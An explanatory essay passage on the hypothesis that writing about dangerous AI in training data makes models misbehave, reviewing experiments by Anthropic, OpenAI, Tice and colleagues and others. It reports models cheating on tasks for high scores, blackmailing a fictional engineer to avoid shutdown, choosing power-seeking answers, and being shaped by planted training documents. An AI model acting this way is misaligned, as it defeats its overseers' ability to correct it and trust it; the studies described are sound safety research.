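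Overconfidence can also make a warning less persuasive. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects the argument, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, that a takeover is more than 98 per cent likely. It raises the concern that such certainty has made people take the issue less seriously. Despair can do harm too, because people who think they cannot prevent a catastrophe have little reason to try. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief" in an essay quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*.

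AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that stories of superintelligent machines make every other problem look small, and that this affects who gets money. It cites, among other examples, the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to research on *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. This shows that the subject attracts money, but it doesn't show that the stories are the reason or that the money would otherwise have gone to the problems AlgorithmWatch cares about.

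### Teaching machines to expect the worst

Published scenarios are now also used to train language models. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. In *post-training*, developers then teach it to behave as an assistant and to solve problems. If the pretraining text is full of AI systems that deceive people and resist being switched off, the model might learn to predict such behaviour from an AI and produce it when acting as one.

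In March 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that a powerful model trained to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals is more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then get an AI company to test the best ones on a large scale. He has called the problem "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

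An Anthropic experiment from 2025 had already found something similar. The researchers trained one version of Claude, the company's AI model, on invented documents reporting that Claude often cheats on tasks to get a high score, and another on invented documents reporting that it never does. The first version cheated more. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* explains that further training aimed at the model's behaviour removed nearly all of this tendency. The researchers also added the documents after pretraining, when such documents probably have more influence than the same text scattered through a huge collection.

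Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis on pretraining itself in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a fairly small model, each trained on about 500 billion *tokens*, or pieces of words. One version learned from ordinary internet text. For another, they removed nearly all discussion of AI, as well as fiction about evil machines, replacing about 9 per cent of the text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent new documents, written by other AI models, in which an AI faced a serious choice. The AI behaved badly in the documents given to one version and well in those given to the other.

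Tice and colleagues then gave each version 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. The bad answer always offered the AI something useful, such as more power or a way to avoid being shut down. Another AI model had written the questions from articles, interviews and a textbook about AI safety. In one question, drawn from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly to its own.

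| Text used in pretraining | Bad answers, questions from articles | Bad answers, questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus examples of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra examples of bad behaviour raised the rate of bad answers only from 45 to 51 per cent on the questions from articles, even though Tice and colleagues had generated nearly 2,800 documents about situations like the one in each question. They had no effect on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. A model that guessed would give the bad answer half the time, so the 51 per cent may reflect confusion as much as bad intentions.

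The better evidence for Turner's hypothesis is that the model gave fewer bad answers when its training data contained almost nothing about AI. But Tice and colleagues removed sober reporting and favourable stories along with the warnings, so their result doesn't show which kind of writing caused the bad answers. The filtered model may also have given fewer bad answers because it had less information about what an AI could gain by misbehaving. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once because pretraining is expensive, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

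### Whether later training removes the effect

Tice and colleagues next gave all four versions the same post-training. When they also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on good examples gave bad answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. The version trained on bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily from a model that has already been trained on many examples of it.

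The improvement may be partly superficial. In a forum post about *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers report that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their earlier rates of bad answers. Post-training therefore seems to have hidden some of what the models had learned without removing it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the test on a model similar to o4-mini, which is closer to the systems people use. During *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained one version on 230,000 of the good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to solve math and programming problems, with no safety training.

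The three versions ranked in the expected order on the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, but the differences were small. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. The versions did not differ significantly on average when they worked as agents, carrying out tasks by themselves. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about the problem, whether the examples are good or bad, may make it easier for a model to learn good behaviour later. It also warns that such documents may only make models better at detecting when somebody is testing them.

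Anthropic got a more encouraging result by training on good examples. In an earlier test, its models had blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. Bad behaviour was more common when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AI behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent.

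The Next Web (2026) quotes a blunter statement by Anthropic's researchers, that the behaviour came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The experiment does not establish this, because nobody removed such text from the training data to see whether the blackmail stopped. Stories about well-behaved AI could help even if stories about evil AI had not caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three similar tests from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. So developers could largely correct the behaviour on these tests without changing how the model's existing training data portrayed AI.

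Two more studies examine how well such documents shape behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first read different descriptions of how they should behave. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this influence is fragile. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for sending out trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. After they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, though it still spoke well of it when asked.

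If a small amount of later training can undo 190 million tokens of good advice, it can presumably undo bad advice too. That is reassuring about stories of evil AI, but it also makes good stories an unreliable remedy. Stories probably matter most where later training gives no guidance. Baines and colleagues trained one model on examples of five of the charter's seven rules. It followed the other two 53 per cent of the time if it had also been trained on text about them, and 19 per cent if it had not. A powerful AI with a real chance to seize control would also be in a situation that its later training had not covered, and nobody has tested whether the stories in its training data would affect its choice.

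### Changing the training instead of the conversation

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples to the training text worked much better than filtering out writing about dangerous AI, and it lowered the average score on tests of general ability by at most 4 percentage points. Filtering could also hinder safety research. A commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* hopes to use early advanced AI to make its successors safe, and doesn't see how that AI could do this without knowing how AI can go wrong.

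A filter that checks documents one at a time also cannot catch everything. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on facts about somebody's tastes, such as a favourite composer. Each fact was harmless and would have passed a thorough safety check, but the model inferred that the tastes were Adolf Hitler's and began to identify as him.

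Developers could also keep the documents but label them. In *conditional pretraining*, they label text as good or bad during training, then prompt the finished model for only the good kind. The model can still learn what the warnings contain without treating them as a description of itself. One commenter on Turner's post feared that giving a model a separately labelled good character could also teach it the exact opposite character, which a user might then bring out all at once. Another commenter asked whether there was any evidence for this effect.

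None of these remedies requires people to stop writing. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked Turner to say so explicitly, because he expected people to use the hypothesis as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warned about AI. Turner hesitated. He thought public discussion would do some harm if the effect was strong and most developers ignored it, and that experiments were needed to measure the effect. He then added a notice headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He did not want pessimists to stop sharing their opinions, and doubted that their silence would make a difference among trillions of training tokens.

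AI Futures Project makes the same point about its own scenarios, calling anything it writes "a drop in the ocean". A 50,000-word scenario is roughly 67,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples to pretraining, equivalent to about 75,000 such scenarios, and this barely changed the model's answers. Shevlane and Dafoe would object that authors should ask what the whole field ought to do, not only how much one publication adds. But the novels and films would still exist even if everyone who worries about AI stopped writing.

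The stronger argument is that the companies training the most capable models can solve the problem most easily. Millions of people write about AI, but these companies are few, and they choose the text their models are trained on. Lewis wanted people to take a biological hazard to the few who could reduce it, and here those few can act without asking the public to keep quiet. Self-censorship would also deprive people of useful warnings, whereas Yudkowsky believed in 2010 that what he was deleting was of no use to anybody.

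Writers can still take the easy precaution of inventing a name for the AI they describe, as *AI 2027* did with Agent-4. An expert told AI Futures Project that documents about a particular model may do more harm than documents about AI in general, because a later model might identify with the one they name.
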